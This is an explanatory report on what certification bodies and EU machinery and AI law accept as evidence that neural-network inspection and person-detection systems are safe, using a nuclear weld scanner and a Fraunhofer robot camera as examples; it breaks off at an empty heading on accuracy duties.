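# What certification bodies accept as evidence that a learned inspection system is safe

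## What a learned inspection system is and who certifies it

A learned inspection system uses a trained model to examine parts, products or work areas, and its errors can harm people. Factories, power plants and shipyards use automatic equipment to look for defects in parts and for people in dangerous places, and a growing number of these systems use a neural network. Engineers train the network on labelled examples, such as scans with and without cracks. It then sorts new scans by the patterns it learned, rather than by rules a programmer wrote, as older software did.

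Before a learned inspection system goes into use, an independent organisation often examines the evidence that it is safe. This report calls any such organisation a "certification body", whether it issues a certificate, an approval or a qualification. Developers can submit test results, design records and explanations. An explanation here is any account of why a model gave an output. An examiner may rely heavily on some of this material and only file the rest.

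### A weld scan and a robot camera

In ultrasonic testing, a probe sends pulses of sound into metal, and a crack reflects part of the sound. An inspector searches the recorded echoes for signs of a crack. Nuclear plants check welds this way during their working life, and researchers have trained neural networks to find cracks in the recordings. The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), which publishes guidance on inspecting nuclear plants, distinguishes four uses of such a network. It can check an analysis that a person has already made, alert a person who still goes through all the data, pick out suspicious areas so that the person looks only at those, or do the whole analysis alone. In the third use, nobody looks at the areas where the network reported nothing, so nobody would catch a crack it missed there. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that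 Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) recommends an independent examination of the network in all four cases. Even a network that only checks a person's analysis needs one, because people who see its results may let them influence their own.

The second example is a camera system that stops a robot. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues are developing it at a Fraunhofer institute in Munich and describe it in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (2026). Three ceiling cameras monitor a robot arm in a laboratory that imitates a production hall, where workers and driverless transport vehicles share the floor. The arm makes a safety stop when the network detects a person but keeps working when it detects only a vehicle, because the designers do not count a collision between two machines as a safety hazard. Conventional motion-detection software runs alongside the network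 as a fallback in case it fails to recognise a person.

The weld network performs product inspection, which means it assesses the condition of an object and people then act on the result. A missed crack does not injure anyone immediately. Whether it later causes an accident depends on how fast it grows, when the next inspection takes place and what other protection the plant has. The robot camera performs a safety function, an action that a machine must carry out to keep risk acceptable, and the arm moves without anyone reviewing the camera's output. The part of safety that depends on such control and protection systems is called functional safety, and it has its own standards and certifiers.

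### Misses and false alarms

Both systems can make two kinds of error. A miss is a crack or a person that the system fails to report. A false alarm, which weld inspectors call a false call, is a report of something that is not there.

The Fraunhofer team tested its network on 2,520 images containing 7,532 labelled people, and the network missed 1,897 of them, about one in four. The team deliberately included hard cases, such as people partly hidden or fully covered, so this rate does not represent ordinary operation. It is still far from the target of fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. To close the gap, Kurzidem and colleagues propose combining successive images. If the system overlooks a person only when the network misses that person in *n* successive images, and the misses are independent, the probability of overlooking the person is 0.2518ⁿ. This probability first drops below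 10⁻⁵ at *n* = 9, where it is about 4 × 10⁻⁶.

The authors acknowledge that the calculation holds only if the misses are independent, and their own findings make that hard to believe. A worker who crouches to tie a shoe looks much the same in nine successive images, and a network that fails on the first will probably fail on the ninth. The dangerous situations they identified (hidden people, unusual poses, unexpected clothing) all tend to last longer than a few frames. The calculation also compares a probability per run of nine images with a rate per hour, which are different units. It shows how a poor detector might become part of an acceptable system, but it doesn't establish whether this one has.

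A false alarm from the robot camera stops the arm for nothing and wastes production time. Developers can usually reduce misses by making a detector more sensitive, but this causes more false alarms, so an examiner can learn little from a detection rate without the false-alarm rate. Lloyd's Register, a British ship classification society, certified a camera system called ZOE that detects people falling overboard. Gibson reports in *Zelim's ZOE named as world's first fully certified man-overboard detection system* that Lloyd's Register found ZOE detected 97 per cent of simulated falls on a cruise ship. The maker's sales director says it gave less than one false alarm a day in field tests, but that figure is the maker's own, not a Lloyd's Register finding.

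The dangerous error depends on the task. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026), in *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, built a prototype that recognises authorised workers at the entrance to a hazardous area. Its dangerous error is a false recognition, which lets a stranger walk into danger, while wrongly refusing a colleague only causes annoyance. For the robot camera, the dangerous error is a failure to recognise.

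A rise in false alarms can also be an early sign that a network will miss cracks. Most of a weld is sound metal, so the network has far more opportunities to raise a false alarm than to miss a crack. If scans begin to differ from those in the training data, ENIQ expects false alarms to increase first, and it advises plants to watch that rate closely. The reasoning is plausible, but ENIQ cites no measurements to support it. The false alarm rate would give no warning of a change that made cracks harder to see without making sound metal look suspicious.

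### Who examines these systems

Five kinds of organisation do most of this work.

Notified bodies are organisations that an EU member state has designated to assess products before sale. One is the certification body of the Danish Technological Institute, a research and technology organisation. Its service page, *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions*, gives the example of a safety camera that detects people around robots.

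Functional safety certifiers judge whether a control or protection system is dependable enough for the risk it guards against. They often use the standard EN 61508, which grades systems by safety integrity level, from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest). According to Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025), the company's AI camera, which stops a machine when a person enters a critical zone, is certified at level 1. The announcement does not name the certifier.

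Qualification bodies decide whether a plant may rely on an inspection method. Under ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), the body can be an outside organisation, a permanent and independent part of the plant operator's company, or a panel that meets for a single case.

Ship classification societies set technical rules for ships and check that builders and owners follow them. *A Review of Nondestructive Examination Methods for New-Building Ships* (Amirafshari, Barltrop and colleagues, 2016) notes that a ship can contain hundreds of kilometres of weld. The societies' rules therefore select a limited number of welds for testing.

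Medicines inspectors work for drug regulators and examine the factories that make medicines, including plants where cameras check filled vials for cracks and particles.

The list is incomplete. In 2025, Germany's accident insurer for the construction industry tested and certified an AI camera for construction machines, according to LUIS, the camera's maker.

These bodies certify different things. ZOE and the Invanta camera have product certificates, which apply to a device. A product certificate usually refers to a standard and a grade. For example, New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* reports that the certificate for Sonair's ultrasonic robot sensor covers safety integrity level 2 and an equivalent grade for machinery.

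Other certificates cover a procedure, meaning a way of inspecting with given equipment. Bureau Veritas (2026), a French classification society, developed and approved a semi-automated ultrasonic method to replace radiography for certain pipe welds on gas-fuelled ships. In nuclear work, a qualification body can issue one certificate for the procedure and equipment and another for the people who use them. *A Bayesian Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the ENIQ Methodology* (Gandossi and Simola, 2007) describes the usual result of qualification as a statement on whether there is high confidence that a specified system will achieve the required capability on a specified component and range of defects. Where the law requires qualification, ENIQ leaves approval of the inspection to the regulator, who treats the certificate as supporting evidence.

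A third group of certificates covers an organisation's management system, which is how it runs its work, including who may approve a change, how staff record faults and when someone reviews the risks. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard for organisations that develop or use AI. Medicines inspectors similarly judge a factory's quality system as a whole. A company can pass a management-system audit without the auditor measuring how many cracks or people any of its networks miss.

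Certification bodies also publish advice that is not a condition of approval. For example, Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE* (non-destructive examination) recommends practices for developing and validating networks that analyse inspection data. It leaves responsibility for the outcome of an inspection with qualified personnel and their organisations.

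### Why a requirement cannot be traced into a network

An examiner of conventional safety software can start from a written requirement, for example that the arm must stop when somebody breaks a light beam. The examiner then finds the part of the design that meets the requirement, the lines of code that implement that part, and the test that runs those lines, and can see if any of these is missing.

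With the robot camera, this chain fails at its first link. The requirement would be to stop for a human being, but nobody can fully specify what a human being looks like to a camera. Engineers use machine learning for exactly such tasks, so the lack of a complete specification is inherent to the method. Kurzidem and colleagues write that "the training data represent the specification". The next link also fails, because no line of code deals with crouching workers. Whatever the network has learned about them is spread across a great many numerical parameters, and an examiner could read them all without learning whether the arm will stop.

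A conventional weld inspection procedure sets out criteria for analysing the echoes and justifies them with physics, but ENIQ concedes that the document cannot include everything an experienced analyst knows. Examiners accept the unwritten knowledge because they are used to judging human experience. ENIQ expects the criteria a neural network learns in training to be more obscure and harder to accept, so it says more evidence may be needed.

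Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson trace the difficulty to two assumptions behind the machinery safety standards: that a system is deterministic, giving the same output for the same input, and that engineers can specify its behaviour in full. The first assumption is easier to meet. A frozen model, whose parameters no longer change after testing, will treat the same scan the same way each time in normal operation. ENIQ insists on frozen software for qualification and then treats the network like any other versioned software package. It also counts consistency as an advantage over human inspectors, whose performance varies. To keep the network learning, a plant operator could train a second copy on new data, keep that copy's results out of live inspections, and submit it as the next version.

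Freezing does not help with the second assumption. A frozen network still repeats its mistakes, and the examiner still has no specification to check it against. A frozen model may also still fall under the special rules for learning systems. EU machinery law uses the term "self-evolving behaviour", and the Danish Technological Institute's working definition includes models that finished their training before use.

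### Assurance weight and documentation

If examiners cannot trace a requirement into the network, they have to rely on other evidence, some of which matters more than the rest. The assurance weight of a piece of evidence is how much it changes the safety decision or the amount of other evidence the examiner demands. A practical test is whether a bad result, or the absence of the evidence, would change either.

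In nuclear inspection, the central document is the technical justification, a written case that the method works, based on physical reasoning, experiments and past results. If it does not sufficiently demonstrate that a procedure is adequate, ENIQ calls for practical trials on test pieces. If trials show that a method finds cracks reliably but cannot measure their size, the parties must either agree on a lower requirement or state the limitation on the certificate or in the technical justification.

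Documentation is material that must be in the file but whose content does not by itself change the decision. A missing mandatory document can hold up a certificate just as a failed trial can, so the effect of its absence is not enough to distinguish documentation from evidence. If any competently written version would satisfy the examiner, the document is not evidence that the system is safe, even if the rules require it.

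Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) lists 18 items for a developer or operator to submit, from a description of roles and responsibilities to a maintenance plan. One item, the evaluation of the model, covers eight qualities, including performance, robustness and explainability. For each quality, the developer should name a metric, say which scores are acceptable and report the score. The sample report sets thresholds only for performance and robustness, such as an accuracy of at least 0.90, and gives no example of a failing explainability score. One reason may be that there is no agreed measure of explainability. Denzel, Brunner and colleagues drew up a certification scheme with the Swiss certifier CertX that lists documentation and technical methods as separate means of compliance. In *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, they report that there are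 many methods for explaining a model but that research on metrics for explanations is still lacking.

Explanations themselves fall into four families:

- Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output, often as a heat map over the image; SHAP and LIME are well-known methods.
- Concept-based explanation relates the output to features that people have names for, such as a helmet or the echo from the tip of a crack.
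- Mechanistic explanation identifies the computation inside the network that produces the output.
- Physical reasoning argues from the physics of the inspection, for example that a crack of a certain size and tilt must return an echo strong enough for the probe to register.

Physical reasoning already counts as evidence in conventional weld inspection. Combined with modelling, it allows a few difficult test defects to represent a whole range, so the examiner can ask for fewer of them. But it explains only the echo, not how a network processes it. For learned systems, ENIQ expects the case to rest more on experiments, with physical reasoning used mainly to justify simulated or artificially varied training data.

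## When EU machinery law requires an outside examiner

From 20 January 2027, anyone who sells the robot camera in the European Union (EU) will have to follow a new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. It sets essential health and safety requirements for machines and their safety equipment. Before selling a product, the manufacturer must show that it meets these requirements through a procedure called conformity assessment. The manufacturer carries out this procedure alone for most kinds of machine, but a notified body may have to take part for products listed in Annex I. Even then, the manufacturer signs the declaration of conformity and takes responsibility for it.

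The Fraunhofer prototype probably falls outside the law, which exempts machinery built for research and for temporary use in laboratories. Suppose instead that a company wants to sell a finished version.

### Whether the camera is a safety component

The European Union defines a safety component as one that its maker intends to fulfil a safety function and sells separately from the machine, and whose failure would endanger people. The machine must also be able to work without it, or with an ordinary part in its place.

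The camera meets all four conditions if its maker sells it on its own. It reduces the risk of a collision by stopping the arm when somebody approaches, that risk rises if the camera fails, and the arm could work without it. Software counts too, so a company that sold only the trained network, for use with the customer's own cameras, would still be selling a safety component.

If the robot's manufacturer builds the camera in and sells both as one machine, the camera becomes an embedded system. Annex I also covers embedded systems, but the outside examination does not extend to the whole robot. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, through which these bodies agree on common practice, confirms this in its *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets* (2026). If a robot manufacturer buys a camera that has already passed, installing it does not by itself require a second examination.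 According to the same sheets, a type-examination certificate lasts at most five years.

### Part A or Part B of Annex I

Annex I has two parts, and the robot camera has a plausible place in each. Part B includes "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons", which describes the camera exactly. Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and a parallel entry covers embedded systems of that kind. The Regulation gives manufacturers less choice under Part A:

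| Place in Annex I | Procedures open to the manufacturer | Notified body |
|---|---|---|
| Part A | Type examination, full quality assurance or unit verification | Always |
| Part B | The same three, or the manufacturer's own assessment if harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement | Unless the manufacturer can use its own assessment |
| Neither | The manufacturer's own assessment | Never |

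In a type examination, the notified body examines a representative design, and the manufacturer then makes sure every unit matches it. Under full quality assurance, the body assesses the manufacturer's quality system, and under unit verification, it checks an individual machine. After any of these procedures, the notified body's identification number appears next to the product's CE mark.

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities presume that a product following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Part B manufacturers can use such standards to avoid the notified body, but the robot camera's maker would struggle to do so at present. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, reported in August that no harmonised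 standards on AI were yet available under the Regulation. Draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) describe a review of about 670 existing standards. The Commission plans to restrict those that do not cover new requirements such as AI safety.

Even if the AI requirements don't concern a camera whose model is frozen, as the manufacturer might argue, an ordinary standard for person detectors may not be enough, because the Regulation also has new requirements on protection against tampering and hacking. In April 2026 the European standards organisations were still preparing the standard for these, EN 50742, and hoped to publish it in October.

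In a similar example, Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* that an AI person detector may need a notified body even if it does not learn in use, as long as no harmonised standard for it exists. The choice between Part A and Part B will therefore probably make little difference to sellers of such cameras in January 2027. It will matter once a suitable standard appears, because a manufacturer under Part B could then do without the notified body.

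Manufacturers with a certificate under the old Directive can keep using it until it expires. If the new AI requirements apply to their product, the European Commission expects them to show that it meets those too, and a notified body can issue a supplementary certificate that covers only the new requirements.

How far a camera may replace a fence is also unsettled. ISO 12100, the main international standard for assessing and reducing machinery risks, is under revision, and the draft would allow alternatives where fixed or interlocked guards are not practical. At the April meeting, France argued that this conflicts with a requirement in the Regulation for physical barriers. Some participants answered that physical guards should not be the only acceptable solution, and the participants agreed that the draft needed work. ISO/TR 22100-5 (2021), a technical report that accompanies the standard,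 covers machine learning but excludes safety-related sensors that use AI.

### What "self-evolving behaviour" means

Part A depends on the term "self-evolving behaviour", which the Regulation does not define. Wolny and colleagues, who work at a Fraunhofer institute and two German federal agencies, read it narrowly. They apply it only to systems that keep learning after sale, which excludes trained systems that have stopped learning.

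On a broad reading, training before sale is enough for a system to count as "self-evolving". The Danish Technological Institute uses this reading, though it acknowledges that the term has no official definition. Intertek (2025), another certifier, argues that the evolution happened during training and shows in operation, and expects most machine learning components in machinery to fall under the stricter rules. Both organisations sell certification services and would gain customers from the broad reading, but their argument still needs an answer.

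The wording of the law mostly favours the narrow reading. If every trained model were self-evolving, the words "self-evolving behaviour" would add nothing to "machine learning approaches". Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation*, part of a French technical reference work, treats self-evolving behaviour and machine learning as separate properties. The Regulation also requires manufacturers to assess hazards from an "intended evolution" of a product's behaviour during its life, and one of its rules applies during the machine's "learning phase". These provisions apply little to a camera that finished learning before it left the factory.

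The law's recitals, the explanatory statements that precede its articles, favour the broad reading. In one, the European Union justifies outside examination by "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity". A frozen network depends on its training data and is just as opaque as one that is still learning. Another recital exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". The frozen camera can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its way of recognising people, so it seems to meet only the first condition.

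The narrow reading would also leave Part A with very little to cover. The Regulation prohibits a machine from changing its own settings or rules in ways that could lead to hazardous situations. Few manufacturers could show that a person detector that retrains itself on the factory floor will never make such a change.

The narrow reading therefore has more support in the text, although the broad one fits the law's purpose better. A manufacturer unsure which reading applies would be safer going to a notified body, because an unnecessary type examination wastes money, but selling a product without a required one breaks the law.

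The Commission's guide to the Regulation could settle the question in practice, but has not yet done so. In November 2025 the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2025) had a 41-member subgroup on AI safety functions and software, and planned for three teams to deliver drafts by 12 January 2026. *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an article by IBF Solutions, a company that sells CE-marking software, reports that as of 11 November 2026 the Commission's expert group had approved four chapters, on cybersecurity and control systems, seat restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. It also reports that the editorial group had not yet fully agreed on the draft about AI safety functions.

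Even a finished chapter would not be binding, as the Commission confirmed at the April meeting. When seat belts were discussed at that meeting, member states warned that courts would follow the legal text rather than the guide. The notified bodies have not agreed on a definition in their own sheets either, although two of the sheets cover the Part A entries for machine learning.

### What goes into the technical file

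Whichever route applies, the manufacturer compiles a technical file and keeps it for at least ten years. The Regulation lists the contents in Annex IV. For the robot camera they include:

- a full description of the product and its intended use;
- the risk assessment, with every applicable requirement and the measures that meet it;
- drawings, with the explanations a reader needs to understand them and the product's operation;
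- the standards applied, or the other technical specifications used in their place;
- the results of calculations, tests and inspections;
- the instructions for use.

If sensor data control a machine's safety-related operations, the file must also describe, where appropriate, the "general characteristics, capabilities and limitations of the system", the data, and the processes of development, testing and validation. This requirement suits learned systems particularly well. The Fraunhofer team would report its test images and the situations in which the network missed people here.

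Annex IV sets no thresholds for any of this, such as an acceptable miss rate or a minimum number of test images, and it does not mention feature attribution or any other way of explaining a network's output. A notified body has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. Wolny and colleagues object that neither the Regulation nor its recitals explain why a machine that meets the requirements would be safe. They want manufacturers to explain this in a structured argument, but concede that researchers disagree about what form the argument should take and that notified bodies might not accept it.

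The file also covers the source code or programming logic of safety-related software, which a national authority can demand if it gives reasons and needs it to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as software written in a programming language so that it is "unambiguous and understandable to humans". The robot camera's code would show how images reach the network and how a detection stops the arm, but the network's parameters fall outside this definition because nobody writes them in a programming language.

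The network's parameters might count as "programming logic", which the Regulation does not define. An authority that obtained them could run the network on its own test images, and would probably learn more from that than from reading the code.

### Logs and reasons

Annex III of the Regulation requires that errors in a control system's logic not lead to hazardous situations. Taken literally, this would rule out any network that ever overlooks a person, but where the state of the art cannot meet an objective, the Regulation requires only that the design come as close to it as possible. Manufacturers can use the safety integrity levels in functional safety standards to specify how close is close enough. In July 2026, the European Union instructed the Commission to add rules for high-risk AI to these requirements, to apply by 2 August 2028.

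Two of the present requirements concern records. All control systems must be able to log interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, and the log must remain available for five years after each upload. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour and is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", its control system must also allow "recording of data on the safety related decision-making process", and the data must remain available for one year. Both records may be used only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request.

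The dispute over self-evolving behaviour therefore affects which records are required as well as the choice of examiner. On the narrow reading, a camera with a frozen model needs the version log but not the record of decisions. The guide does not help here yet. According to IBF Solutions, the guide's chapter on control systems covers the version log and resistance to outside influences.

Despite the phrase "decision-making process", the manufacturer probably does not have to record why the network decided as it did, because the rule requires only data and sets no standard for how understandable they must be. The camera's manufacturer could probably comply by storing the images, the detections with their confidence scores, the stop commands and the software version. An authority could then see that a worker was in view for two seconds and that the network detected nobody. It could reproduce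 the miss by running the same images through the same version, but it would not learn what about the worker caused the miss. If it also requested the network's internal signals, somebody would have to interpret those too.

This duty to keep logs gives a notified body little assurance when it decides on a certificate. No records of use after sale exist at that point, so the examiner can check only that the camera is able to record the right data. If the logs later show that the camera does not meet the requirements, the manufacturer must correct, withdraw or recall it.

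The version log also shows whether anyone has changed the camera since its assessment. A change that the manufacturer did not plan counts as a "substantial modification" only if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and also makes new guards, protective devices or measures for stability or strength necessary. Whoever makes such a modification must carry out a new conformity assessment. A factory that retrained the camera on its own images and made it worse at detecting people might therefore not need a new assessment, unless the arm now required extra protection.

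The closest thing to a duty to explain is in the section on ergonomics. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must communicate its planned actions to operators in an understandable way, "such as what it is going to do and why". A display beside the robot showing that the arm is stopping because someone has entered the work area would probably be enough. The requirement is meant to reduce strain on the people who work with the machine, so the reason has to make sense to them but need not satisfy an engineer. It doesn't protect a worker whom the network overlooks, because the arm then keeps moving and the display shows no warning.

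### When a defect detector needs no outside examiner

The Regulation usually treats a defect detector differently from a person detector, even though a missed defect can do as much harm as a missed person. For example, a camera above a conveyor belt may be used to reject cracked castings. Missing a crack does not make the conveyor more dangerous to the people beside it, so the camera has no safety function and neither part of Annex I includes it. The manufacturer assesses the inspection line without an outside examiner, mainly for ordinary hazards such as moving belts.

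The Regulation does not always require a notified body to examine an inspection system, even when a missed defect could kill someone. Lifting chains, for example, fall under the Regulation as products in their own right, and a chain that snaps can drop its load on somebody, but Annex I does not list them. A chain manufacturer who relies on a network to find cracked links must describe this check in the technical file, among the means of keeping production in line with the design, but does not need a notified body to examine it.

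The weld network from the nuclear plant is neither machinery nor a safety component of a machine, because it is a program with no moving parts that analyses ultrasonic recordings on a computer. A motorised scanner would be machinery, but its assessment would cover injuries such as crushed fingers rather than missed cracks. The Regulation also exempts machinery in nuclear installations where compliance could undermine nuclear safety, and machinery on board seagoing vessels. Anyone who wants an outside opinion on such systems has to go to the qualification bodies and classification societies.

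Whether a system needs an outside examination depends largely on what the manufacturer intends it to do. Wolny and colleagues list possible safety-critical uses of AI, such as monitoring the danger zone of a circular saw, and note that some of these systems already run as assistance functions. A system that nobody relies on to reduce a risk does not by itself trigger an outside examination. The risk assessment must cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, so the manufacturer should expect workers to trust an assistance system too much.

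A defect detector comes under the stricter rules when people's safety at the machine depends on it. Suppose the casting camera now checks workpieces before a fast lathe spins them. A cracked piece could burst and throw fragments at the operator, so the lathe will not start if the camera finds a crack. If the manufacturer's risk assessment relies on this check, the camera performs a safety function. On the broad reading of "self-evolving behaviour", it then belongs in Part A and needs a notified body.

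On the narrow reading, a frozen version does not belong in Part A. Part B lists devices that detect people, but not crack detectors. It also lists "logic units" for safety functions, and unless the camera counts as one, the manufacturer could assess the system alone, with or without a harmonised standard. From January 2027, the meaning of an undefined term may decide whether anyone outside the company examines the evidence for this kind of system.

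## What the EU AI Act asks providers to explain

Machinery law requires some manufacturers to record data about a network's decisions but barely addresses the reasons for them. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, goes further by setting rules on how well people must be able to interpret a system's outputs. In some cases, a notified body has to check that a product meets these rules. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, and a few fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

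The strictest duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act, postponing these duties and exempting machinery from most of them. As a result, a boiler with a built-in crack detector now comes under different rules from the robot camera.

### Two routes to high-risk status

Product law is one way an AI system can be classed as high-risk. Annex I of the AI Act, a different list from Annex I of the Machinery Regulation, names EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and pressure equipment. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside assessment of the product. An assessment that covers only matters other than safety, such as radio interference, does not count.

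The other route is Annex III, a list of uses that, according to the law firm Cooley, includes employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit and critical infrastructure. Another law firm, Steptoe, notes that the infrastructure entry includes safety components used in supplying electricity, so it might cover the weld network in the nuclear plant. A provider can still treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, but must document that judgement and register the system in an EU database. A provider could perhaps argue this for a network that only checks an analysis a person has already finished, but it would be hard to argue for one that determines which parts of a weld nobody looks at.

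For inspection systems, both routes depend on the term "safety component", which the European Union redefined in the Omnibus. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A component whose failure would endanger people or property also counts, whatever its purpose. Two new paragraphs clarify that systems serving only "non-safety related aspects" of things like convenience or quality control are not safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

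A camera that rejects boilers with scratched paint is clearly exempt. A network that searches a boiler's welds for cracks in the factory is harder to classify. The exemption doesn't cover it, because looking for cracks is a safety-related part of quality control. However, the network stays in the factory when the boiler leaves, and one of the Omnibus's recitals describes a high-risk system of this kind as a component of the product. Lawmakers may have mentioned quality control because they thought some factory systems would otherwise be safety components. Even so, the new paragraphs keep the link to a product, so a factory inspection network probably falls outside the high-risk rules, even if a boiler later bursts because of a crack the network missed.

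### What a notified body may inspect and test

Annex VI of the Act sets out a procedure called internal control, in which the provider checks its own work. Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, lists three checks: whether the quality management system meets the Act's requirements, whether the technical documentation shows that the AI system meets them, and whether the design and later monitoring match the documentation. All the uses in Annex III follow this procedure except biometric systems. So even if the nuclear weld network is high-risk, the Act does not require a notified body to assess it, although a qualification body may still examine it under nuclear rules.

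The Annex VII procedure involves a notified body. The German testing and certification organisation VDE explains that biometric systems need this procedure when no harmonised standards or common specifications are available. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission adopts, usually because a standard is missing.

The European Commission's page *Annex VII* sets out what the notified body may examine. The body reads the technical documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It can require further evidence or tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it carries out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. It can obtain the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient, and it must give reasons for the request.

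This order makes tests easier to check than explanations. A notified body can run its own scans through a system and count the misses without seeing the parameters. It would need the parameters to verify a mechanistic explanation or some kinds of heat map, but not to check methods that use only inputs and outputs, such as LIME. Where it needs the parameters, the body has to take the provider's explanation largely on trust until it can show that other ways of checking are not enough.

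If a system fails the Act's requirements, the notified body refuses the certificate and must give detailed reasons. If the training data are at fault, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Annex VII has no equivalent remedy for a poor explanation. After approval, the body periodically audits the provider's quality management system and may run more tests.

Article 43(3) sets out a third procedure, for products such as boilers. The product law determines who carries out the assessment, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. The amended article also gives the notified body most of the Annex VII powers, including those over data, tests and the model. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards. If the product has high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied standards or common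 specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

A notified body for boilers is not automatically qualified to assess neural networks. The European Union now uses codes to define each body's field, some for types of product and some for types of AI. A body that assesses a network for ultrasonic recordings in pressure equipment would probably need both the code for pressure equipment law and the code for signal and audio data. Existing notified bodies can assess high-risk AI for the time being if an earlier review has confirmed their competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A recital limits this interim power to 18 months from 27 July 2026. Read literally, the recital would end the power about six months before the duties for products begin, but the article itself sets only the deadline for applying.

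### Where the Act requires explanations

Five articles and Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, affect what a provider or deployer has to explain. They serve different readers. Some require accuracy figures, but none specifies a measure for the quality of an explanation.

| Provision | Does it require an explanation of outputs? | Whom does it serve? | Is there a measure of quality? |
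|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Partly: the system's general logic and the aids for interpreting outputs | Authorities and notified bodies | None named for explanations |
| Article 13 | Yes, in the form of information for interpreting outputs | Deployers | None for explanations, though the instructions must state accuracy |
| Article 14 | Indirectly: overseers must be able to interpret outputs correctly | People who oversee the system | None, though correctness is testable |
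| Article 15 | No | Deployers, who receive the accuracy figures | Yes, for accuracy |
| Article 86 | Yes, of the system's role in a decision | People whom the decision affects | Only the words "clear and meaningful" |

Article 11 requires documentation that shows the system complies and gives authorities and notified bodies what they need to assess it. According to the European Commission's page *Annex IV*, the list of required contents is a minimum, but each item applies only as far as it is relevant to the system.

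The most relevant item, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, covers the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". The last phrase fits a simple formula better than a neural network. A provider can explain why a formula gives a weld's thickness a large coefficient, but nobody could usefully describe the relevance of a single parameter among millions. If "parameters" means input variables instead, either a feature attribution or a paragraph on which features of an echo matter and why might be enough.

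Annex IV of the adopted Act (European Union, 2024) requires providers to assess the measures that help people interpret outputs, and to list the metrics used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with the other requirements. A provider could therefore report a score for its explanations, but the Act doesn't specify which score to use or what result would be good enough.

Smaller companies can give all this information on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept. How much of the "general logic" these companies have to explain will depend on the form's design.

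Article 13 is the closest the Act comes to a general duty to explain outputs. Under the amended text on the European Commission's page *Article 13*, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable", so a provider whose network has no such function may have nothing to describe.

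The provider would still have to make the output interpretable, but it would not necessarily have to explain the network's reasoning. Suppose the weld network reports a crack 4 mm deep, marks its position on the scan and gives the usual error of its depth estimates. An inspector can interpret that and act on it without knowing what made the network report a crack. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, describes explainability techniques as a way to help meet several points of Article 13, rather than as a requirement.

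Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system while it runs. According to the European Commission's page *Article 14*, the provider must enable them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limitations, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes as overtrust in AI outputs.

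An explanation could have measurable value here, because an overseer's interpretation of an output can be right or wrong. A provider could give inspectors scans of welds whose condition it knows, show the explanations to half the inspectors, and compare how often each group accepts a wrong result. If the explanations made inspectors more willing to accept results that miss a defect, they would work against Article 14. The Act does not require such a trial, so a provider could present a heat map as an interpretation tool without showing that it reduces mistakes.

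Article 86 gives a right to an explanation, but it hardly concerns inspection. According to the text quoted in *Article 86* on the legal website RGPD, a person can ask a deployer to explain a decision based on the output of an Annex III system if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant might use this right. It does not extend to safety components under product law or to the infrastructure entry in Annex III, so neither a worker hit by the robot arm nor a neighbour of the nuclear plant could rely on it.

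*Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this right. The Omnibus did not postpone it, but delayed until 2 December 2027 the rules that make Annex III systems high-risk. It is hard to see which systems the right would cover before then.

### How the accuracy duties differ

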